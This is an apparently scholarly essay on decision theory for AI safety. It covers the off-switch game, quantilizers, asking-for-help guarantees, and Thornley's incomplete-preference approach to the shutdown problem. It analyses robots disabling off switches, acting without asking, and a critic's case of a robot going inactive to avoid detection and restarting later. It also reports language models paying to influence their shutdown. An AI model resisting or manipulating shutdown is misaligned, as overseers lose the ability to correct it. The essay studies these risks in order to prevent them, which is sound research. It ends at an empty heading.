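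In Pram and Schipper's example, a project has three items, a, b and c. The first bidder is aware of a and b, which would cost him 23 and 41, so he bids 64. The second is aware of b and c, which would cost him 38 and 29, so he bids 67. An ordinary auction would choose the first bidder, although neither bid covers the whole project. In their proposed procedure, a mediator combines the bidders' lists of items and tells both bidders about all three. Each then has to add the cost of the item he missed, without changing the figures he has already given. This repeats until nobody adds anything.

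The first bidder adds 16 for item c, which brings his total to 80. If the second adds 10 for item a, his total is 77, so he now has the lower bid and wins. In a reverse second-price auction, the winner receives the second-lowest bid, here 80, so he makes a profit of 3. Exaggerating his costs could not have raised that payment and could have lost him the contract.

Pram and Schipper prove that with suitable payments of this kind, bidders do best by reporting truthfully, including about what they are aware of, and that the outcome is efficient given the bidders' combined knowledge. The designer cannot announce in advance which outcome will follow from which bids, because she may not be able to describe the outcomes. She can commit only to a general property such as efficiency. Their result addresses a common complaint that auctions are unsuitable for complex projects because they stop buyers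 from learning from sellers.

The procedure pools the bidders' awareness but does not reveal items that neither has thought of. If the project also needs such an item, d, both totals will be too low and the wrong bidder may still win. Efficiency is also a different aim from getting the buyer the best deal, and Francetich and Schipper describe designing buyer-optimal rules for several bidders as an open problem.

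## The off-switch game when the robot finds another option

The contractor and the buyer had different aims, so one could profit from what the other had missed. In the off-switch game, a robot and a human both want what is best for the human, and the robot must decide whether to let her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) devised the game to study an old worry about machines with goals. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that under certain conditions a robot will prefer to leave the switch alone. This is a safety guarantee, a claim that an agent will not choose a harmful option, given stated assumptions about its options and beliefs. The robot in the game has only three options.

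### Why the robot waits

The robot has an act in mind and moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off;
- tell the human what it proposes and wait, so that she can either switch it off or let it go ahead.

The robot is unsure how good the act would be for the human. She knows how good it would be, although she can't write down everything she wants. Suppose the robot has credence 0.8 that the act is worth +10 to her and credence 0.2 that it is worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. If she judges correctly, she allows the act only when it is worth +10.

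EU(act) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

EU(wait) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

EU(switch off) = 0

So the robot should wait. To see why this holds in general, let U be the value of the act. Waiting gives a different result from acting only when U is negative, because the human then replaces a loss with 0. It gives a different result from switching off only when U is positive. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is therefore the smaller of these amounts:

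P(U < 0) × average loss when U is negative = 0.2 × 10 = 2

P(U > 0) × average gain when U is positive = 0.8 × 10 = 8

Neither can be below 0, and both are above 0 if the robot thinks the act could be good or bad. Even a robot with credence 0.99 that the act is good does better by waiting, though only by 0.1.

The result depends on the human's decision reflecting what the act is worth. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off regardless of the act's worth, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the robot should act at once. In an earlier attempt in 2015, Nate Soares and others adjusted the robot's utilities directly. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

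### When the human can be wrong

Now suppose the robot becomes aware that the human might make the wrong decision, with a probability p that doesn't depend on the act's value. This is a refinement, because each of the robot's two possibilities splits into one where she judges correctly and one where she doesn't.

| | Good act, she is right | Good act, she is wrong | Bad act, she is right | Bad act, she is wrong |
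|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Credence* | 0.8(1 − p) | 0.8p | 0.2(1 − p) | 0.2p |
| **Act** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Switch off** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EU(wait) = 0.8(1 − p) × 10 − 0.2p × 10 = 8 − 10p

Acting is still worth 6, so the robot stops waiting once p exceeds 0.2. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot with credence c that the act is good should wait only if p is below 1 − c, meaning it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

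Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Her error probability is 1 / (1 + e^(|U|/β)), where |U| is the amount at stake and a larger β means a less reliable human. With 10 at stake, she errs more than a fifth of the time if β is above about 7.2. With 100 at stake and β at 7.2, she errs about once in a million decisions. Waiting for her decision is therefore safest when the stakes are high, provided that her mistakes are slips. If she misunderstands the act, she may be just as likely to be wrong about a large loss as about a small one.

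A much smaller error rate can be enough to stop a confident robot from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant called Rob is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer might be misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the probability of this is ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A sufficiently confident robot will not ask, however small the error rate is.

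Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the design. Engineers hoped to avoid specifying exactly what people want by having the robot ask. But the robot's decision to ask now depends on its prior over what people want, which is presumably just as hard to get right. This objection seems correct against the claim that the robot will always wait, but the robot might still usually wait.

Waiting also differs from learning, because a robot that waits can't go ahead after the human says no. If the human is wrong a quarter of the time, waiting has an expected value of 5.5. After a "no", the probability that the act is good would still be 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, so a robot that could listen and then decide would act whatever she said, for an expected value of 6. "Listen, then decide" is a fourth option, and it is never worse than waiting if listening itself doesn't reduce the payoff.

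Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. In the example, doing so is worth 7.5 if the source is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while waiting for a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 7. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the human being the only source as a third condition for deference, besides the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

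The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise and that learning does not change its options. Neth doubts that machines will meet the first assumption, because exact conditionalisation takes too much computation. A robot that expects its awareness to grow has a further reason to doubt it, because new possibilities can change its credences in ways that conditionalisation doesn't allow. New options violate the second assumption.

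### A plan that was not on the menu

In the example with the reliable human, waiting is worth 8 to the robot. If the robot then thinks of a different plan that it values at 9 and that doesn't involve asking her, it stops waiting. The proof is still correct, but it compares waiting only with acting and switching off, not with the new plan.

The robot can recover part of the guarantee if it can also propose the new plan and wait. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with credence 0.95 and −10 with credence 0.05, so that carrying it out without asking is worth 9 on average. Proposing it to a human who always judges correctly is worth 9.5, so the robot once again does better by asking. But it will now ask only if her error rate is below 5 per cent, whereas before the limit was 20 per cent. She may also make more errors in judging a plan she has never considered than in judging the act she knew about.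 So adding options does no harm in this model if the robot can propose every new plan and wait for approval, and if people can judge unfamiliar plans well.

That second condition is hard to meet, because the robot may know things about the plan that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this imbalance in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the human knows which of two operating system versions she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

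| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. If she knew everything it knew, it could always ask without loss. But in some games, giving the human more information or the assistant less makes the assistant ask less often under the best joint policy.

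Garber and colleagues assume that both players know the structure of the game. A human who is unaware of the robot's new plan is at a greater disadvantage than the human with the wrong code, because she may not know what to ask.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies a version of this game in which the agent has a small set of utilities intended to guarantee that people can still correct it or switch it off. The off switch counts as functional in a situation exactly when the agent would end up switched off if it waited and received the answer "off". One could apply this test to the situation an unlisted plan leads to, but only if the agent's model predicts that situation correctly.

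Having more options also makes it harder to keep a robot both safe and useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots with different numbers of options and found that giving a robot a certain incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more options. Adding a single option can break a guarantee. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a simulated "child" learns to care for others under a "mother" who can interrupt its rewards. If the child gains an action that disables the mother, and care earns it less than about 0.82 times its own reward, it keeps to what it was taught about care and switches her off.

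### Which options need checking again

The economist Amartya Sen studied a condition, known as alpha, that can save engineers from repeating much of their analysis whenever the robot thinks of a new option. An agent satisfies alpha if any option it would choose from a menu is one it would still choose after other options are removed. Someone who would pick the plum from an apple, a pear and a plum should still pick it when the apple is gone. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites Sen's proof that an agent's choices fit a pairwise ranking of the options exactly when they satisfy alpha and a companion condition, gamma. Gamma requires that an option the agent would choose from each of two menus is one it would also choose from the combined menu. An agent that maximises expected utility with fixed credences and utilities satisfies both conditions.

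Let S be the old menu, N the new options, and T the two together. Let C(S) be the set of options the agent might choose from S. There may be several if they tie. Suppose the agent might choose x from T.

- If x is in S, then by alpha x is also in C(S).
- Otherwise, x is in N.

So the agent's choice from the larger menu is either something it might already have chosen, which is in C(S), or something new, which is in N. If engineers have shown that everything in C(S) is harmless, they only have to check N. If the robot thinks of a plan worth 9, it switches to that plan, and if it thinks of one worth 7, it keeps waiting. Neither plan can lead it to take the original act without asking, because doing so is still worth only 6. Someone writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could keep the old analysis and add a few pages on the new options.

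Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, require a stronger condition, path independence:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B)

An agent that satisfies path independence can choose from the combined menu of A and B by first choosing from A and then comparing the result with the options in B. In one version of the off-switch game, the human has a favourite risotto recipe and the robot proposes a new one. If she satisfies path independence, the robot only needs to find out how the new recipe compares with her favourite, not with every recipe she has rejected.

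Sen himself came to doubt that alpha always holds. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose the smaller of two slices. If the host then brings out an even larger one, the guest takes the slice he has just refused. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, attributes to Sen the view that no formal consistency condition is valid for every rational choice. Similarly, a robot trained never to take the most drastic option available might accept a plan it had rejected once it discovers a more drastic one.

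One can keep alpha by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the largest slice" and "taking this slice when there is a larger one" are different options. But then every old option counts as new whenever the menu grows, so engineers have to check them all and alpha no longer saves them any work.

A more common problem with relying on alpha is that it compares choices made with the same preferences, whereas a new thought can also change the agent's credences, as it did for the filmgoer. Suppose the robot thinks of a new plan that turns out to be poor, but in doing so also realises how easily the human could misjudge such matters, and raises its estimate of her error rate from 0 to 0.25.

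| | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 6 | 6 |
| **Wait** | 8 | 5.5 |
| **Switch off** | 0 | 0 |
| **New plan** | – | 3 |

The robot now acts without asking, an option it had previously rejected. An engineer who checked only whether the robot chooses the new plan would see that it doesn't, and would miss this change.

An agent's choice can change even if it keeps the old ratios between its credences. The robot's credences that the act is good or bad are still 0.8 and 0.2, just as the tenant still thought a higher rent 1.5 times as likely as the alternative when she decided to buy. Alpha allows engineers to skip the old options only if the ranking of those options has not changed. Under Karni and Vierø's theory, the ranking stays the same when an agent discovers a new option and learns nothing else. If the discovery also changes what the agent expects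 from the old options, engineers must redo the whole analysis.

### Guarantees that do not depend on a ranking

Other safety guarantees restrict what an agent may choose, how often it may choose it, or when it may choose on its own. Each is affected differently when the agent becomes aware of new options or outcomes.

| What the guarantee requires | If the agent thinks of a new option | If its credences change | What the agent gives up |
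|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting has the highest expected utility** | Engineers must compare the option with waiting | The guarantee may fail | Little, as long as the human judges well |
| **The agent chooses only from a permitted list** | The agent can't use it | The list stays the same, but something on it may turn out to be harmful | Every good option that people left off |
| **The agent picks at random from the best of what people would do (a quantilizer)** | Its probability is limited by how often people would choose it | The limit holds, but people's own choices may turn out to be more harmful than anyone thought | Most of the benefit of rare, excellent options |
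| **The agent asks for help when something is unfamiliar** | A helper decides, if the agent notices that the option is new | The agent may ask more or less often | Time, and any promise of doing better than the helper |

A list of permitted options is the easiest to understand. If the robot's list contains only "wait" and "switch off", finding another plan makes no difference, whether that plan is worth 9 or 9,000. The drawback is that the list also excludes useful new options. For example, the conservationist could never have used the chemical if it had not been on her list.

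How well a list protects depends on whether it contains single actions or whole plans. A list of 50 harmless primitive actions, such as computer commands, permits 50¹⁰, or nearly 98 quadrillion, plans of ten commands each, and nobody has checked them all. Listing whole plans solves this problem but allows the agent to do much less. A list also doesn't protect against mistakes about what is on it. Releasing a moth could have been on a list of approved pest controls because nobody had considered that the moth might eat something else.

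### Quantilizers

A quantilizer makes it possible to use a wide range of options without always picking the one that scores highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the proposal, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent

1. starts from a base distribution, such as how likely people are to choose each option;
2. ranks the options by expected utility;
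3. keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution;
4. picks from this fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With q = 0.1, it chooses at random from the best tenth of what people would do. No option can become more than ten times as likely as it was before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the base probability of option a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, so that Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q. If every option has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

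expected cost = sum of Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × cost(a)

If people's choices have an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit, because it always chooses the option with the highest score, which might be the most harmful one.

A new option that people would never choose has a base probability of 0, so the quantilizer never chooses it either. Carey presents Taylor's proof that if an agent gives any probability to an option outside the base distribution, there is no limit to how badly it might do. Engineers can add new options to the base distribution, but the guarantee is then relative to the new distribution.

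A quantilizer can violate alpha and still keep its guarantee. Suppose people are equally likely to choose any of ten options. With q = 0.1, the agent always takes the best one. If we add ten worse options that people would choose just as often, the top tenth contains two options, and the agent picks the second best half the time. Engineers therefore can't ignore the old options when new ones appear, but they can still rely on the guarantee's limit of ten.

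The limit applies to good options too. If people would choose the plan worth 9 once in a thousand decisions, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in a hundred. The protection also weakens over a sequence of choices. If the agent quantilizes each of three steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's weaknesses. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the limit at a factor of ten, but it requires a base distribution over plans.

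Carey shows that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on how good the neglected part of an option's value can be. Without that limit, people's choices might look acceptable on average only because a few excellent outcomes make up for some terrible ones, and the quantilizer might select the terrible ones. In three simulated tasks, systems trained to maximise a flawed score did well on the score but badly at what the designer wanted. Quantilizers did better than them, but clearly beat imitation of people in only one task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. In a newsletter discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

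The most serious difficulty for awareness growth is that people may be unaware of the costs of what they do. A base distribution built from early industrialists' choices, for example, would have included a lot of coal burning. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have up to ten times the expected cost of its base distribution. If the true expected cost of people's choices is 0.05 and not 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost may be as high as 0.5, not 0.01.

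### Asking for help

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, starts from the view that no amount of training can prepare an agent for everything. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter can't tell from its training whether breaking a vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

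An agent can't rely on trial and error if mistakes are permanent. Plaut imagines an agent with two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. If the agent can't tell them apart, it can only find out which is which by trying one and risking a reward of 0 forever. Any guarantee therefore needs some further assumption. Plaut and colleagues assume that a mentor can show the agent what to do. They also assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, though less reliably the more the situations differ.

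Under these and some standard technical assumptions, they prove that an agent can do almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. Both the number of requests and the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of requests equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

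The theorem measures how unfamiliar a situation is but doesn't account for unfamiliar options. A robot in a room it knows well might think of a plan that nobody has tried there, and nothing in the room would prompt it to ask. Engineers could treat a new option as a new situation, which seems the natural fix. Features that the agent is unaware of are harder to deal with. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, but on Innes and Lascarides's farm, two different years looked identical to an agent that couldn't see how they differed.

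In practice, agents have difficulty detecting that something is unfamiliar even when they can see it. In one video game, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Plaut reports that several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the agent went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked.

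Without a mentor, an agent can fall back on something known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Plaut and Sarah Liaw prove that such an agent can approach the best possible results if each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution and rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent explores only close to what it knows, so it may miss good opportunities further away. Plaut and others also told 12 language models to quit tasks when they could not rule out harm. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Plaut cautions that the experiment does not separate the effect of quitting from that of a reminder to be careful.

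The guarantee only promises results close to the mentor's own, so it doesn't protect the agent from a hazard the mentor is unaware of. The agent also has to be willing to ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty, and suggests training agents to be uncertain about their objective so that they have a reason to ask. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. An agent that trusts its own judgement more than the mentor's has as good a reason not to ask as Rob had with the hotel.

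## An agent with incomplete preferences that meets an unforeseen choice

The robot in the off-switch game could rank all its options, so engineers only had to work out where a new one belonged. Some agents have no complete ranking. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley imagines a traveller who is choosing between a safari (A) and a scuba diving holiday (B) but can't compare their attractions. If A− is the same safari for $50 more, the traveller prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either safari.

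A and B are incomparable rather than equally good, as deploying and refraining are on DiGiovanni's account. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. The traveller's preferences are incomplete because she has a preferential gap between the two holidays, which is a lack of preference that persists despite small changes in price.

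### Why a designer might want gaps

Elliott Thornley thinks that such gaps in an agent's preferences could keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

The difficulty comes from a theorem of Thornley's, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose the chance that an agent's shutdown button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it interferes to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4.

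EU(leave) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

EU(prevent) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

EU(cause) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

An agent that values staying on at 10 and shutting down at less than 10 will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. If it valued shutting down at more than 10, it would try to get the button pressed. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if the two values are exactly equal, and then even a slight improvement to either option would make it prefer that option.

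A lack of preference between two options, unlike indifference, can survive a small improvement to one of them. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have a preference between two histories only if both have the same length. Such a robot prefers five coins to four in a ten-minute run, but has no preference between a ten-minute run and a twenty-minute one, however many coins each would bring. For uncertain choices, Thornley adds timestep dominance. The robot compares options separately for each time at which shutdown might come, and rejects an option that does worse than another for some of those times and better for none. If blocking the shutdown button costs a coin, the robot ends up with one coin fewer no matter when shutdown comes, so it does not block the button.

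*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two matters differently. It describes each act as a pair, a shutdown instruction and the act itself, and requires that preferences over one part not depend on preferences over the other.

### Swapping down to a worse holiday

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is a money-pump argument. In such an argument, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, although it knew beforehand what choices it would face (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). Suppose the traveller holds a ticket for A. A travel agent offers to exchange it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A, she may accept. The travel agent then offers A− for B, and she may accept again. She now has the safari she started with and $50 less.

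John Wentworth and David Lorell argued on grounds like these that agents with gaps in their preferences follow dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than another strategy they could have followed. Petersen denies this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The traveller's preferences allowed both swaps but required neither. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would be in a worse position, because her preferences would require every swap round the circle. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never even permit one. An agent whose preferences contain no such circle is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead, but that alone doesn't make it opportunistic.

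As a remedy, Thornley suggested in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent who has turned down an option should never choose anything they like less than that option. The traveller turned down A, so she refuses A−.

### A rule for judging whole plans

Petersen's version builds on strong maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed for choosing from a single menu. The agent

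1. strikes out every option to which it strictly prefers another;
2. strikes out any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and repeats this until nothing more goes.

The second step matters if, say, the traveller is indifferent between A− and a city break but has no preference between the city break and A. Without that step she could pick the city break, although it is no better than an option she has rejected.

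Petersen calls the extended rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if and only if

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point;
- (b) no other plan that passes (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

Clause (b) has to compare plans against everything that was available earlier. Comparing only B with A− would not help, because the traveller never preferred B to A−. At the start she can keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end with A−. She prefers A to A−, so only the first two plans are permissible. Once she has swapped A for B, A is no longer available, and both B and A− pass (a). Clause (b) then rules out A−, because it was impermissible at the start while B was permissible. She never has to choose something she likes less than an available alternative, because (b) only decides among plans that have already passed (a).

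Petersen proves that agents following this rule are opportunistic when they know which choices lie ahead. The result covers "naive" agents, which choose their favourite remaining plan afresh at every point, and "sophisticated" agents, which predict their own later choices and work backwards from the end. If chance events intervene, the proof for naive agents, but not the one for sophisticated agents, assumes that an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Strong maximality alone would not guarantee that sophisticated agents are opportunistic. A third type, like the updateless driver in the game of Chicken, sticks to its first plan, so it never carries out a plan that looked worse from the start.

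This seems to answer the money-pump objection when the agent knows what sequence of choices it will face. The objection depends on the agent considering each swap in isolation, which incomplete preferences don't require.

### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

An agent that always refuses A− after giving up A may start to look like one that prefers B to A−. Petersen calls this trammelling. As choices accumulate, fewer options remain permissible, until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. The gaps in its preferences would then be of no use for shutdown.

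Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen when the agent knows the sequence of choices. They distinguish what an agent may choose, what it must choose, and what it does choose. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose either at the start and would be free again tomorrow. The traveller's refusal of A− does not show that a gap has been lost either, because A− was never acceptable on a menu that included A.

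In the online discussion, one critic asked why engineers should not simply build an agent with complete preferences that behaves the same way. Petersen replied that no such agent would behave the same way for every set of options. Given A, A− and B, the traveller may choose A or B, but not A−. A traveller who was indifferent between A and B would do the same. But if B+, a better version of the diving holiday, is added, the indifferent traveller would have to choose B+ over A, while the original traveller might still choose A.

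### A− turns up late

Now suppose the traveller believes she will face only the choice between A and B. She picks B and gives up A. The travel agent then offers her A− in exchange for B, a possibility she had not considered.

When she knew the whole sequence, A was on the same menu as A−, which is why she should refuse A−. Here she has faced two separate choices, first A or B and then B or A−. An agent that looks only forward considers just B and A−, has no preference between them, and may take either. An agent that remembers giving up A will notice that A− is worse than A.

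| | Remembers forgone options | Looks only forward |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice, A or B** | Either | Either |
| **After giving up A, B or A−** | B only | Either |
| **Can it end with less than it gave up?** | No | Yes, with A− |
| **Does it still choose freely between B and A−?** | No | Yes |

The forward-looking agent's loss can grow without limit. Suppose the travel agent keeps surprising her with an offer of the other holiday, raising the price by $50 each time the offer is the safari and then matching that increase for the diving. After twenty swaps, she has the original safari but pays $500 more for it, even though no single swap went against her preferences.

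Petersen has the agent take its earlier choices into account. Under Global Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent adds the newly discovered branch to the original tree of choices and checks whether a currently acceptable option would have been less choiceworthy from the beginning than another that is still available. It ignores surprises it might have met on branches it did not take. If the traveller keeps A and later hears that swapping would have led to a free upgrade, she has been unlucky, but someone with complete preferences who was indifferent at the start would have been unlucky too.

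The remembering traveller avoids the loss but is trammelled, meaning that she reliably chooses B over A− despite having no preference between them, as Petersen says. In a known tree, an agent could avoid sure losses and keep its preference gaps, but when a worse version of an option it had passed up appears unexpectedly, it has to give up one or the other.

An agent that refuses A− because it remembers a safari it can no longer have looks a little like someone who can't let go of a sunk cost. This resemblance need not count against the agent, because *Choices without preferences (2025)* uses incomplete preferences to give a rational analysis of the sunk cost effect and other well-known anomalies.

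### How far the damage can spread

Petersen classifies awareness growth by whether it brings new outcomes, which only partly matches the division into refinement and expansion. If a surprise only adds new choices among outcomes already in the tree, condition alpha rules out trammelling.

New outcomes can cause trammelling, as can most kinds of expansion, but Petersen proves a limit for cases where outcomes fall into classes and the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes. However often the tree grows, the best outcomes of different classes never become compulsory or forbidden relative to one another. In Thornley's proposal, each class contains the histories of one length. If a robot could collect at most 1 coin in a run of 2 steps, 4 coins in 5 steps, or 9 coins in 10 steps, it would always be free to choose among those three results.

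The guarantee is limited because the best result in each class is often unavailable. Suppose the robot gives up the 5-step run with 4 coins for the 10-step run with 9, then discovers a way to finish after 5 steps with 3 coins. Only the 10-step run is the best in its class, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the rule makes the robot choose the longer run every time. If it had instead given up the 10-step run and then discovered a way to finish after 10 steps with fewer coins, it would choose the shorter run every time. Both cases would disappoint an engineer who wanted the robot to have no systematic tendency towards shorter or longer runs.

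The limit also depends on being able to sort outcomes into such classes. Histories of different lengths can be sorted this way by design, but outcomes with ordinary gaps in preference between them usually can't. The traveller can't compare the safari with the diving, yet she would presumably prefer a safari that came with a million dollars to either. Since she can compare the safari with the money to both holidays, the three can't be sorted into such classes.

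Refinement is harder to classify. Suppose the traveller learns that the safari has a dry-season version and a wet-season version. If she can pick the season, this adds new outcomes and the limit may apply. If the tour company picks it by lot, this adds a chance event. Petersen left unforeseen choices involving chance for later work, though he suspected that the main conclusions would still hold.

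The results also take the agent's preferences over newly discovered outcomes as given. They require those preferences to be transitive. Otherwise the traveller might prefer A to A− and A− to B without preferring A to B, so she could give up A for B and then find that A− is better than what she holds. But awareness growth can change an agent's preferences as well as her options. If the wet season makes the traveller rethink what she wants from a holiday, her old rejection of A− may no longer be a reason to refuse it. Clause (a) helps a little, because it lets her take A− if she comes to prefer it to B, whatever she gave up before.

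### Wentworth's objection and Petersen's reply

Wentworth accepted that agents with gaps in their preferences need not lose money, but questioned whether this helps with shutdown. On his reading, a robot following Petersen's rule picks a plan when someone first turns it on and then acts as if its preferences were complete. All the trammelling would then happen at the start. If the plan involves the shutdown button staying unpressed, the robot may stop anyone from pressing it. Wentworth argued that safety depends on what the robot does, even if its preferences would also have permitted something else.

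Petersen replied that permissibility matters because, if several histories are permissible, the robot has no reason to shift probability from one to another, and so no reason to tamper with the button. He agreed that his rule alone does not produce a robot that people can shut down. Thornley's other principles have to do that, and Petersen had not yet formally described an agent that satisfies all of them together.

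A second critic imagined a robot that arranges to restart later in better circumstances, then lets itself go inactive to avoid detection. In the holiday example, this is like moving from A to B to reach A+, a better version of A. If the robot declines, it passes up a sure gain, and if it accepts, it has manipulated its own shutdown. Petersen answered that the rule permits both A+ and B, so nothing pushes the robot towards A+. The critic was not satisfied, because the prospect of A+ still rules out staying with A. Both are right about the rule, but they disagree about whether an agent that is permitted to take this route is safe enough. I would not want the rule alone to settle that.

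In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth restates the designers' requirement: the robot should never spend resources to change the button's state, in either direction, but should still spend them to get better results within each state. This behaviour amounts to a preferential gap, however the robot works internally. Thornley agreed with this part of the analysis and was optimistic about building such an agent.

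### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, so that it learns to vary them. Researchers then score it on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins expected at that length / most coins achievable at that length)

Neutrality is highest when every possible length is equally likely. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in small grid worlds that contained coins and a button for delaying shutdown. The agents learned to be useful and neutral.

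Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks, including the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about eight billion parameters each. They also tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
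| **Average probability of paying to influence shutdown** | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| **Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice** | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row matters more for safety, although the second is impressive. Under timestep dominance, the probability of paying should be 0. A model that pays with probability 0.30 at each of ten independent opportunities has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of paying at least once.

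Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot. Suppose a robot can collect one coin in a short game, or two if it presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, but still gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin it can at each length. If the longer game held 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thorstad also doubts that this loss is necessary, since a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people would take it into account. That reply assumes the agent's values are roughly right, which Thornley hoped not to rely on.

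Both scores are also defined for a given list of possible lengths. With two lengths, a fully neutral robot shuts down at the earlier time half the time. If it then discovers eight further ways to delay shutdown, each by a different amount, there are ten lengths, and a fully neutral robot shuts down at the earliest time only once in ten. This happens because the newly discovered options are all ways of staying on, not because the robot has come to prefer survival. Timestep dominance would still rule out any delay that requires the robot to give something up, so the risk comes from delays that require no sacrifice.

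## Trained agents that find strategies nobody listed

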